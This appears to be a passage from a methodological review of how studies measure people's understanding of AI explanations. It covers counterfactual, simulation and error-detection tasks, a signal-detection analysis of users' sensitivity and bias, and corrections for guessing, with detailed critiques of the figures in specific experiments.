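Choosing a change can take even more work. In the restaurant example, the additive program recommends A, which has 19 points, while B and C have 17 each. Suppose a test requires users to choose which of four changes would alter the recommendation.

| Change | New total for A | New total for B | New total for C | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend 4 lowers A from 3 to 2 | 18 | 17 | 17 | A |
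| Friend 1 raises B from 4 to 5 | 19 | 18 | 17 | A |
| Friend 5 raises C from 1 to 4 | 19 | 17 | 20 | **C** |
| Friend 5 raises A from 1 to 2 | 20 | 17 | 17 | A |

A solver who takes the options in order has to rerun the rule for each one, which makes mistakes easy, especially with the seven eligible restaurants that Waterschoot and colleagues used. Another solver might notice that A leads by two points, so a single change has to shift the gap by at least three. That solver can find the answer almost immediately. Both know the rule equally well, but the second will probably be faster and make fewer mistakes.

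One weakness of the question is that the right answer is the only change bigger than one point, so a participant who knows nothing about the rule will get it right by picking the biggest change. Changing the last option so that friend 5 raises A from 1 to 4 would fix this, because that change is just as big but only puts A further ahead.

The other weakness is that the question can't detect users who wrongly believe the least-misery rule was used. These users would be puzzled that A won, but they would still choose the same answer. The change to C raises its lowest rating from 1 to 4, above B's lowest of 3, and none of the other three changes alters the least-misery winner.

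If users create their own changes, they can't guess the right answer from a list, but they can make edits that would work under almost any rule. For example, changing all five friends' ratings of A to 1 would stop the program from recommending it, but a user who had learned little could still make that edit. Researchers therefore have to restrict the edits. They also need a comparison group without explanations, because there is no chance level to compare the results with.

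### Predicting a fake-review detector and fooling it

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* is a good test of whether prediction and editing measure the same thing, because each of its 173 participants did both with the same model. The model classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, and was either a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight, or BERT, a neural network that processes text. Both models were right about almost 90% of reviews. People are right about 60% of the time, roughly, so participants couldn't rely much on their own sense of what a fake review looks like.

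For each review, participants first guessed the model's output. They then had up to three minutes to edit the review to make the model less confident in its output and, ideally, switch to the other one. The model's answer and confidence updated as they typed. The edited review had to describe the same experience of the hotel, so participants could change "My husband and I" to "We" but couldn't make up a complaint about a rude receptionist.

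Participants saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. During training, most groups saw highlights on the words that an explanation method scored as important. The highlights disappeared for the test reviews, although participants could still see how the model responded to their edits. The control groups never saw highlights.

Participants working with the logistic regression saw its actual word weights. For BERT, separate groups saw attributions from LIME or from integrated gradients, another common attribution method. Two more groups saw the weights of a "student", a simple linear model trained to imitate BERT. One of these two groups also got a list of the 20 words the student most associated with genuine reviews and the 20 it most associated with fake ones.

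| Model and explanation | Outputs guessed correctly | Test reviews flipped | Average drop in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, none | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression, word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT, student weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
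| BERT, student weights and word list | 55.7% | **31.6%** | **23.6** |

Although no explanation clearly improved the guesses, the group with the word list flipped about two and a half times as many test reviews as BERT's control group. After adjusting for differences between sets of reviews, the researchers estimated the gain at 18.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). If they had tested only simulation, they would have concluded that the word list was useless.

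LIME didn't help with either task. The student weights without the list came out ahead of the control group on both, but none of those gains was significant at p < .05. For the logistic regression, the evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The text describes the extra three-point drop in confidence as significant at p < .05, but the table marks it only as p < .1 and gives an interval from −0.2 to 6.0.

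People who saw the word weights highlighted during training flipped 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. On the test reviews, which had no highlights, they flipped 16.0%, compared with 15.0% in the control group. They could use the weights while looking at them, but seem to have remembered too little to do much better than the control group on new reviews.

The researchers think the tests gave different results because a person may learn a few associations without learning how the model combines them. Someone who knows that a certain word pushes BERT towards "fake" can make a useful edit, but to predict the output they have to weigh that word against everything else in the review. The researchers therefore consider editing the more sensitive measure and recommend that others use it.

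This is plausible, but the comparison is a little unfair to simulation. The guessing scores combine the training and test reviews, so they include early guesses, made when participants had seen few explanations or none. The editing scores in the table come only from the test reviews. A benefit that built up slowly would therefore look smaller for guessing than for editing. Participants also earned 20 cents for each flipped output but only 10 for each correct guess, which may have encouraged them to learn what was useful for editing.

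The word list was also unusually well suited to the editing task. A person who remembers a few words from it can insert ones associated with the other class and delete ones associated with the current class. Participants did this on the test reviews, where about 18% of their insertions and 17% of their deletions contained words from the list. They had learned something real about BERT and could apply it to reviews they hadn't seen. But another explanation might have taught them just as much in a form that was harder to use for editing.

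### Counterfactual explanations are a separate matter

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output, such as "if friend 5 had given C a 4, the program would have recommended C". It's easy to confuse this with a counterfactual task, in which the user must work out what a change would do. Researchers can use either without the other. For example, Lage and colleagues set counterfactual tasks with explanations that were only lists of rules.

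*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) tested counterfactual explanations with a prediction task rather than a counterfactual one. The 127 participants saw facts about a person, such as weight and the amount drunk, and predicted whether a simulated app would classify that person as over the legal alcohol limit for driving. After each of 40 training predictions, one group read a counterfactual explanation, such as that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another group read that John was over the limit because he drank four units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. All three groups then made 40 more predictions without feedback or explanations.

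Across both phases, the group given counterfactual explanations predicted 63.6% of the app's answers correctly, compared with 61.4% for the group given causal explanations and 59.0% for the control group. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant (p = .003). So counterfactual explanations can help people with a task that contains no counterfactual questions, but the gain was only 4.6 percentage points, and the advantage over causal explanations could be due to chance.

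### When the questions resemble the explanation

*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger effect in an experiment that combined counterfactual explanations with counterfactual questions. The 252 participants saw explanations of rejected loan applications. A point-based explanation gave one set of values that would have led to approval, such as an applicant income of $854. A region-based explanation gave a range for each feature, such as $412 to $1,013, and guaranteed approval if every feature was within its range. Whether the explanation appeared as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines made no clear difference to participants' scores.

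Each participant answered 12 questions with the explanation on the screen:

- Four asked which change was most likely to get an application approved. Participants chose between two changes and "neither".
- Four asked whether the model would accept a new set of values.
- Four gave an approved application and asked which of its four features, if changed slightly, was most likely to cause a rejection.

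People given regions averaged 9.24 correct answers, and people given points averaged 5.46. The group given regions scored higher on all three kinds of question. By my calculation, random guessing would give about 4.3, so the group given points did only slightly better than chance. VanNostrand and colleagues had no group without explanations, so they can't say whether the points helped.

The appendix shows why regions had such an advantage. To write a question about small changes, the researchers took values that fitted the region and moved one of them close to the end of its range. The correct answer was the feature they had moved. Participants who saw the ranges could find it by checking which value was closest to a limit, while those who saw a single point couldn't see the limits and had to guess how far each value could safely move.

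The other questions also used values that did or didn't match the explanation. Suppose a new applicant earns $900 and all the other values are acceptable. Someone who sees the range from $412 to $1,013 knows that the model will approve the loan, while someone who sees only $854 has to decide whether $900 is close enough. Participants' descriptions fit this difference. Of the 127 people shown regions, 59 described checking whether values were within the ranges, and 45 of the 125 people shown points described judging how close the values were.

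So the questions did favour regions, but the result is still useful. Real applicants can rarely hit an income of exactly $854 and need to know how much room they have, so an explanation that tells them is better for them than one that doesn't. The experiment is good evidence that people can read ranges and apply them to a given case. It is much weaker evidence that they understood the model better, because they never had to predict its output for a case the explanation didn't cover.

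In *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2019), the explanation and the test match even more closely. Participants, many of them staff at the retailer Ahold Delhaize, saw a table listing the values behind a sales forecast and the range in which each value normally led to a reasonable forecast. They had to say whether the forecast would be badly wrong and what would have to change to make it reasonable. Of the 44 people given these explanations, 84.1% answered each of two prediction questions correctly, and 75.0% correctly answered the one question about changes. The researchers had planned to ask a control group the same questions, but dropped the idea because people in a trial run found the questions confusing without the explanation. The scores therefore show that most people could use the table, but not how much it helped them.

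A fairer comparison would use questions that didn't come from either explanation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) came closer to this. Its participants estimated the number an AI would predict, then saw its actual prediction. Different groups also saw points, intervals, feature importance scores or no explanation. Only the intervals significantly improved understanding of the model compared with no explanation.

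This suggests that the advantage of ranges doesn't depend entirely on questions about ranges. It doesn't show how much better ranges are than points, because one explanation can clearly beat the control group and another narrowly fail to, even if the two differ very little.

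## Error detection: judging whether an output is right

Error-detection tasks test whether users can notice when an AI system is wrong. Studies define "wrong" differently, so a user can do well under one definition and badly under another.

### What counts as an error

Suppose the additive restaurant program recommends C instead of A. That breaks the program's own rule, and a user who knows the rule can detect the error from the ratings. Waterschoot and colleagues asked people to judge whether outputs were right in this way, as did Lage and colleagues when they had people verify recipes for aliens.

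A working program follows its own rule, so researchers have to plant outputs that break it. Users can spot an error by predicting the output and comparing it with the one shown, so the task is close to model simulation with a yes-or-no answer.

Now suppose the program recommends A, as its rule requires, but friend 5 rated A so low because they are allergic to shellfish, which is most of what A serves. The recommendation is then a bad choice, but the explanation, that A has the highest total, doesn't mention the allergy. A user who understands the program perfectly may therefore approve the recommendation, while someone who knows friend 5 well but has no idea how the program works will reject it. In most real mistakes, too, the model works as it always does but its output is false about the world.

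A model can also give right answers for bad reasons. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer whose model detects knee arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. Its answers could all be right at that hospital, so checking them one at a time wouldn't expose the problem.

To test whether explanations help people spot a flawed classifier, researchers asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some of the classifiers relied on an irrelevant signal that the researchers had planted in the training pictures. Without explanations, the median rating for these classifiers was 4. Among people who had not been warned about such signals, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered it only to 3. The median fell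 to 2 only in the group that was warned and also saw scores for how much the classifier relied on particular concepts.

One explanation showed which training pictures had most influenced the classifier. People who saw it without a warning gave flawed and sound classifiers the same median rating, 3. The explanation seems to have made them warier without helping them tell the two apart.

Occasionally the explanation itself contains the error. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 129 students checked a language model's worked solutions to school maths problems, and some of the solutions contained planted mistakes.

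### Why understanding the model is not enough

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the allergy problem. Let *f*(*x*) be the true answer for an input *x*, and *g*(*x*) the model's output. The model is wrong wherever *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) differ. Most explanation methods compute the explanation from *g* alone, so users can learn about *g* from it. But once users have seen the output, they can't learn anything more from the explanation about *f*, or about where *f* and *g* differ, unless they know something about the subject.

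Their example is an alien who is sorting articles by topic but can't read any human language. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with sport, but it still can't tell whether the article is about sport. A developer who can read the article can compare the model's associations with what the article is about, which is why explanations can help people debug models.

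The argument assumes that the model's output already contains all the information the model can provide about the truth, which is a strong assumption when the output is only a yes or no. If an explanation shows that the model gave one answer with 51% confidence and another with 99%, even the alien has a reason to doubt the first more, provided that the model's more confident answers are more often right.

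Knowledge of the subject can also mislead people. Chen and colleagues discuss a detector of fake hotel reviews that gives weight to the word "Chicago". The word may be a real clue, because the hotels were all in Chicago and people who invent a review tend to leave out specifics such as the street or neighbourhood. But a sensible reader might take the weight on "Chicago" as a sign that the detector has gone wrong.

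### Why the share of correct answers misleads

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge 100 outputs, 50 of which are wrong. Ana rejects 40 of the wrong outputs and 15 of the right ones. Ben rejects 30 of the wrong outputs and 5 of the right ones. Both judge 75% of the outputs correctly, but Ana would be the better person to check for dangerous errors, while Ben would waste less time on false alarms.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates these two ways of scoring 75%. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. It starts from two rates:

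- The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong outputs that the user calls wrong.
- The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right outputs that the user calls wrong.

The theory assumes that each output gives the user some impression of wrongness, and that the user calls it wrong when the impression passes a threshold. If the impressions follow two normal distributions with equal spread, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones, the distance between their averages is the user's sensitivity:

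*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d′* of 0 means that the user can't tell right outputs from wrong ones at all. The position of the threshold is the response bias:

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A positive *c* means that the user leans towards answering "correct", and a negative *c* means that the user leans towards "wrong".

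| | Ana | Ben | Someone who always answers "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate *H* | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate *F* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Sensitivity *d′* | 1.37 | 1.53 | none |
| Bias *c* | −0.16 | 0.51 | extreme |
| Accuracy if 50% of outputs are right | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| Accuracy if 80% of outputs are right | 72% | 84% | 80% |

Ben is slightly better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, but he leans strongly towards answering "correct". He could score about 78% on the balanced set if he lowered his threshold for calling an output wrong, while Ana is already close to the best score she can get.

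The last row is more worrying because, when 80% of the outputs are right, someone who accepts every output without looking scores 80% and beats Ana, who catches four errors in five. A high score on such a test may show only that the model is usually right. Using equal numbers of right and wrong outputs fixes this, but it doesn't separate sensitivity from bias, so researchers need to report *H* and *F* as well.

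A user who rejects every output catches every error, so the number of errors caught doesn't by itself show whether users can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends placing true but surprising statements among the errors, so that users who reject everything lose points.

Sensitivity is hard to measure with only a few questions. If someone catches every error, *H* is 1 and *z*(*H*) is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of wrong outputs, and likewise 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of right outputs. With one wrong output and one right one, the corrected rates can only be 0.25 or 0.75, so *d′* can only be −1.35, 0 or 1.35. In the restaurant experiment, each person answered just two error-detection questions,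 far too few to estimate anyone's sensitivity.

When the set is unbalanced, the correction can also give a nonzero *d′* to a person whose answers don't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. With 20 wrong outputs and 80 right ones, a person who always answers "correct" gets a corrected *H* of 0.024 and a corrected *F* of 0.006, which gives a *d′* of about 0.5.

### Two explanations with the same accuracy

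Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge whether a language model's answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. There were five groups of 25 participants, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

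The paper gives the share of right and wrong answers that people accepted, from which *H*, *F*, *d′* and *c* follow.

| What participants saw | *H* | *F* | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 45.8% | 39.6% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 46.0% | 25.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0% | 34.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0% | 26.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
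| Arguments for and against | 53.1% | 32.3% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

People who saw the reasoning trace and people who saw arguments on both sides each judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. But Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while the traces led people to accept answers whether or not they were right.

The figures don't support that contrast. People with traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer (75.0% against 60.4%), but about the same share of wrong ones (54.0% against 54.2%). Their sensitivity was as high as that of the group with two-sided arguments. The two groups differed mainly in bias, because the traces made people more inclined to accept an answer. That is a good reason to prefer two-sided arguments where missing an error could do serious harm, but the paper gives a different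 one.

These estimates are also noisy. Each group judged about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so each *d′* has a standard error of nearly 0.2, and even the improvement over showing the answer alone could be due to chance.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), a larger experiment, found a shift in bias without a clear change in sensitivity. Its 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words, so the "signal" was the theme rather than an AI error. Accuracy and *d′* didn't differ significantly between designs, but people who received an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present. The shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. People who knew more about the task were more sensitive, but their knowledge had no effect on their bias.

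### Do explanations help people spot wrong predictions?

Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) tested this with data about real people in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Each of their 300 participants made ten practice decisions and then 50 more. Half predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and half predicted whether someone had a high income. Within each half, a third had no AI, a third saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with an explanation. The explanation was a short rule listing the facts that were enough to produce the prediction, whatever the person's other details. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

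The AI's predictions were correct about 84% of the time for income and 69% for reoffending. Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong (p < .001), and explanations didn't significantly change this. For income, seeing the predictions made people more accurate, and adding explanations didn't significantly increase their accuracy further (p = .28). For reoffending, neither predictions nor explanations had a clear effect on accuracy.

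On the income task, people who saw explanations did much better than people without any AI. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without a group that saw only the AI's predictions, a researcher could easily have credited the explanations for the difference.

They take people following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong as evidence of some ability to recognise bad predictions. But the same pattern could appear without that ability. People without AI predicted reoffending correctly 64% of the time. If the AI's mistakes are no harder for people than its other cases, someone with that accuracy who ignores the AI will agree with about 64% of its right predictions and 36% of its wrong ones, and so will appear to follow it more when it is right.

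Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help were more accurate than the AI's predictions. Ten of those 14 saw no explanations, and four did. The other 186 would have done at least as well by accepting every prediction. The experiment had only enough people to detect medium-sized or larger effects, and it tested one kind of explanation, so it's good evidence against a large benefit from these rules, but not against a small one or against explanations in general.

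Other explanations did better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam. People who saw a language model's explanations agreed with 89.2% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. They got 72.5% of the questions right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answers and 60% for the AI alone. One plausible reason is that an explanation of an LSAT answer is an argument readers can check against the question, while a rule about a defendant's age and record gives them little to check.

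### Finding bad recommendations and saying how to fix them

If an explanation helped people find errors but left them unable to say how the system should improve, whether it looked good would depend on the task. Researchers sometimes cite *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) for a result like this. The system in that study recommended computer-science papers. A local explanation listed two to four terms that explained one recommendation, and a global explanation listed the 80 terms that mattered most to the whole feed.

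In an exploratory study, 30 researchers built their own feeds and rated how strongly they agreed that they could say how the system should change. Those with both global and local explanations agreed more strongly than those with only the global one (p = .015) or only local ones (p = .030). Neither difference was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the self-ratings didn't test whether participants could actually say what should change.

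A controlled study with 30 participants then tried to confirm this and to test error detection. Participants saw six recommended papers, three of them irrelevant to the feed's topic, and judged whether each was relevant. They then ranked three more papers, one of which the system had wrongly scored as irrelevant. They had to rank these as they thought the system would, not as it should, so this second task actually tested model simulation.

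No planned comparison was significant, including the one about improving the system. Global explanations had an advantage only in speed, and only on one of the two feeds, which 22 people used. On that feed, people with only the global explanation finished both tasks faster than people with both kinds of explanation (p = .020 and .018, uncorrected), though they may have been faster because they had less to read. They weren't clearly faster than people with only local explanations. When Radensky and colleagues imposed time limits in a follow-up, no explanation made people clearly better at finding the errors.

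## Why scores differ when understanding is the same

In the restaurant experiment, the same people did best on error detection and worst on the counterfactual questions. Their understanding of the program's rule presumably stayed the same from one type of question to the next. The questions themselves can cause gaps like these in several ways, and simple arithmetic shows how large a few of these effects are.

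### Guessing

To compare questions with different chance levels, researchers can rescale the scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 1. If *p* is the accuracy and *c* the chance level, the corrected score is

(*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

The formula assumes that a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Their accuracy is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives the corrected score. Examiners can get the same result by deducting 1/(*n* − 1) of a point for each wrong answer to a question with *n* options, which is how *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* defines the correction. People who test AI models use it too. *MuseBench* (2026) applies it to questions with varying numbers of options, and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies it to a set of tests with different chance levels.

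Waterschoot and colleagues did not correct their scores. The table below shows corrected scores, calculated for this report from their published figures. The calculation assumes that the simulation and counterfactual questions had four options each.

| Explanation | Simulation | Counterfactual | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 → **0.64** | 0.52 → **0.36** | 0.82 → **0.64** |
| Sentence | 0.81 → **0.75** | 0.54 → **0.39** | 0.91 → **0.82** |
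| Sentence and chart | 0.74 → **0.65** | 0.53 → **0.37** | 0.84 → **0.68** |

Correcting for guessing removes the gap between simulation and error detection scores in the group without explanations. In the sentence group, a gap of seven points remains, but that is little more than the standard error of the difference. Guessing could therefore account for the whole gap between these two tasks. It does not explain the low counterfactual scores, which are further behind simulation after the correction than before.

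The assumption of four options has a limited effect. The paper says only that these questions had "four or more options". If they had seven, one for each restaurant the group hadn't yet visited, the corrected scores without explanations would be about 0.69 for simulation and 0.44 for counterfactual questions. With ten options they would be 0.70 and 0.47. Simulation would then score higher than error detection, by less than one standard error. Even if the two tasks had different numbers of options, the counterfactual score would be at least 12 points below the simulation score, because with four or more options the corrected simulation score can't be lower than 0.64 and the corrected counterfactual score can't be higher than the raw 0.52.

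Exam results give some reason to trust the correction when only the number of options differs. In *The effect of the number of distractors* (2021), the share of correct answers fell steadily from 90% for questions with one wrong option to 81% for questions with seven. After correction, the scores for all seven kinds of question were between 0.78 and 0.83, with little sign of a trend.

The usual criticism, which *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* traces back to the 1920s, is that people usually have partial knowledge, rather than either knowing an answer or guessing blindly. A user who can always rule out two of the four restaurants and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average. The formula turns this into 0.33, as if the user knew a third of the answers and nothing about the others. A corrected score is useful for comparing tests, but it isn't the share of answers that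 people knew.

### Reasoning in several steps

Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that a counterfactual question takes several simulations in a row. If it takes two, and people without explanations get each one right 73% of the time, independently, they would get both right 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% of the time, close to the 52% they scored. The response times also fit, since counterfactual questions took about twice as long.

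This calculation isn't in the paper either, and it works less well for the other groups. In the table below, the second column is the simulation score squared. The third is the share of people who got both of their simulation questions right, which follows from the published means and standard deviations.

| Explanation | Two independent simulations | Both simulation questions right | Actual counterfactual score |
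|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Sentence | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Sentence and chart | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

For the sentence group, the prediction is 12 points too high, but that could be chance, since the gap is only about 1.7 times its standard error. The assumption of independence is a more serious problem. Someone who knows the rule will probably get both simulations right, and someone with the wrong rule may well get both wrong. The third column shows this pattern, with more people getting both questions right than independence would predict.

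If answering a counterfactual question took only two simulations by the same person, the counterfactual score should be close to that third column. It is lower in all three groups, with a shortfall across all 271 participants of about 12 points, roughly three times its standard error. So the close match in the group without explanations is partly luck, and counterfactual questions seem to involve something more than two simulations. One possibility is that people who try each option in turn run a third or fourth simulation.

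Another reason is that some tests make people reason backwards. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while they changed one attribute of a wine or mushroom, by as little as possible, to make a neural network give the other answer. Students who had a list of weights could predict the network's answer by roughly adding up the contributions. To change the answer, some worked out how far the total was from zero, picked the attribute with the largest weight and divided the distance by that weight. One student needed to remove 290 points, saw that height had a weight of 90, and divided to get "3 point something".

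That takes a lot of arithmetic, which people avoid if they can. Some students repeated a change they had made earlier, whether or not it suited the new case. Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted a computer model of these strategies to the answers from their main experiment. They estimated that about 43% of the edits by people with decision trees came from this shortcut, which was also the least successful strategy. Low scores on such a task may partly show that people didn't think the effort was worthwhile. Participants also learned the network's answer after every prediction but got no feedback on their edits, so they couldn't tell that the shortcut was failing.

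Lage and colleagues also found counterfactual questions harder, so the pattern isn't limited to restaurants. But extra work doesn't always lower accuracy. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), more complicated explanations slowed people down considerably but had much less effect on accuracy. Each newly defined concept in an explanation added about five to eight seconds. When people have no time limit, some of the difficulty shows up only in response times.

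### What the question gives away

Showing the user an output makes an error-detection question easier, even for people who never guess. Suppose participants predict the recommendation themselves and compare it with the one on the screen. Those without explanations predict correctly 73% of the time, so they would accept a correct recommendation 73% of the time.

People in this group reject an incorrect recommendation whenever they have predicted a different option, even if their own prediction is also wrong. With four options, a wrong prediction will match the wrong recommendation only about one time in three. The other two thirds of wrong predictions still lead to the right verdict, which adds 18 points and raises the score from 73% to 91%. If one of the two recommendations is correct and the other isn't, the average of 73% and 91% is 82%, which is the score this group got.

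This account predicts the same scores as the correction for guessing, whatever the number of options, so we can't tell from the scores which is right. But people who guess know they don't know the answer, while people who compare can be confidently wrong about what the program would do and still get the point.

Rejecting a wrong output can also take less work. In the small example with three restaurants, a user can reject C after adding up two rows of ratings, but needs all three totals to predict the recommendation. The full experiment had seven eligible restaurants, so a quick rejection could save several sums. This may be one reason error-detection questions took people only 37 seconds.

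Multiple-choice questions also let people find the answer by eliminating the other options. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes measuring this in AI models by pooling the options from several questions and asking the model to match each question with an answer. Five questions with four options each make a pool of 20, so the chance of guessing a given answer falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 20. A model that recognises the right answers keeps its score, but one that was choosing the least implausible of four options may now pick an answer to a different question. The drop in its score measures how much it had relied on elimination.

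Nobody seems to have tried this on users of explanations. It would suit counterfactual questions, where people may pick a change because it looks big enough to matter. But 20 possible changes might be too many for a person to read.

### Remembering the explanation

If the explanation is taken away, the test measures memory as well as understanding. In the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, removing the explanation lowered the scores of people given decision trees, both for wines (from 74.8% to 63.9%) and for mushrooms. It made no clear difference to the scores of people given lists of weights.

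The students who thought aloud made the reason fairly clear. To follow a tree from memory, they had to recall an attribute, its threshold and which attribute came next, and a slip at any point could send them down the wrong branch. One student compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. With weights, they could forget the numbers and remember only that, say, high alcohol pushed the prediction one way and vinegar taint the other.

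How much people have to remember also depends on the task. Predicting a decision tree's output requires remembering every threshold along the path, while changing the output may require only one. One student remembered the threshold at the top of the tree and moved the value to the other side of it. A user who remembers only that threshold could therefore do reasonably well at changing outputs but badly at predicting them.

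Bin Rawshan and colleagues report that memory limits made no difference to counterfactual performance. This is weak evidence that counterfactual tasks generally demand little memory, because every participant had first practised with the same explanation for about half an hour, making 40 predictions. The result might differ if participants did the counterfactual task straight after the explanation.

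### Which cases the test includes

Two tests of the same program can differ in difficulty just because the top options have closer scores in one of them. If the additive program recommends a restaurant that is ten points ahead, a user who makes a small mistake in the sums will still predict the right one, but if the restaurant is only one point ahead, the same mistake may lead the user to predict the wrong one.

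Counterfactual questions tend to need scenarios in which the top restaurants have close totals. Ratings run from 1 to 5, so changing one friend's rating can move a total by at most four points, which puts another restaurant clearly ahead only if the winner's lead was three or less. Simulation questions have no such limit. If a researcher draws simulation questions at random but writes counterfactual questions so that they have an answer, the counterfactual ones will probably involve harder sums. This could have contributed to the gap that Waterschoot and colleagues found, because they used new scenarios for the different questions. Lage and colleagues avoided most of the problem by giving all versions of a question the same logical structure.

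Choosing test items causes a different problem when the explanation only approximates the model. Bin Rawshan and colleagues could control how often the decision tree agreed with the neural network on the items they chose, but not on the altered wines and mushrooms that participants created. On the wine data, participants who were given trees changed the network's answer in only 26.8% of trials.

Some of those people may have read the tree correctly. If the tree's threshold for alcohol is 11, moving a wine from 10.9 to 11.1 changes the tree's answer, but the network's answer may not change until 11.8. In the researchers' computer model, edits that went further past the threshold succeeded more often, which they take as a sign that the tree and the network had different boundaries. The 26.8% therefore reflects the quality of the tree as well as the participants' understanding of it, and the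 instruction to make small changes would have caused more edits to fail because of the mismatch.

### Information the explanation leaves out

A user can understand an explanation completely and still be unable to answer a question about the model if the explanation doesn't contain the answer. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice when this happens.

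The 200 participants were online workers in the UK, and 79% said they knew little or nothing about machine learning. They read explanations of a model that uses seven measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to predict whether someone has a high or low risk of a chronic disease. The model was a logistic regression for about half the participants and a decision tree for the rest. The researchers chose these models because both are simple enough for every explanation to be accurate, so a misleading approximation couldn't cause a wrong answer.

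Each participant saw four explanations in random order, each supposedly for a different disease and a different patient:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement is to the model overall
- a map of how the prediction for one patient changes with two of the measurements
- a counterfactual sentence, such as that the patient would have been low-risk with a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30
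- the model itself, as a tree or as an equation with a table of weights.

Participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer while they could still see the explanation. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them true or false. For example, the bar chart shows whether glucose is the most important measurement, but not whether a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk, because the bars show the size of each measurement's influence, not its direction.

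| Explanation | Correct when the explanation gave the answer | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Map of two measurements | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual sentence | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

(The three approximate figures follow from the regression coefficients in the paper.)

Participants did significantly worse on the unstated information with every explanation. With three possible answers, blind guessing would give 33%, and participants scored below that in three of the four cases. The correction for guessing would make those three scores negative. It assumes that wrong answers come from blind guesses, which is clearly not true here, since many people believed the explanation had told them something it hadn't.

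Participants were also fairly confident, averaging 72 out of 100 for the stated information and 67 for the unstated, a small drop compared with the drop in accuracy. People who were right were more confident than people who were wrong when the explanation settled the statement, but less confident when it didn't. This reversal was significant for the importance chart and the model itself. People who read the stated information well were not significantly better at noticing what was missing (p = .10).

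Some of this may be because participants were reluctant to answer "cannot infer". They chose it for about 1.9 of their eight statements on average, although it was right for four. Xuan and colleagues rightly point out that people weren't using it as a lazy default, but participants may have felt that a proper answer had to be "true" or "false". Others may have answered from what they already knew. Anyone who has heard that a high BMI goes with diabetes might well agree that a higher BMI would raise the predicted risk, without thinking that the bar chart showed this.

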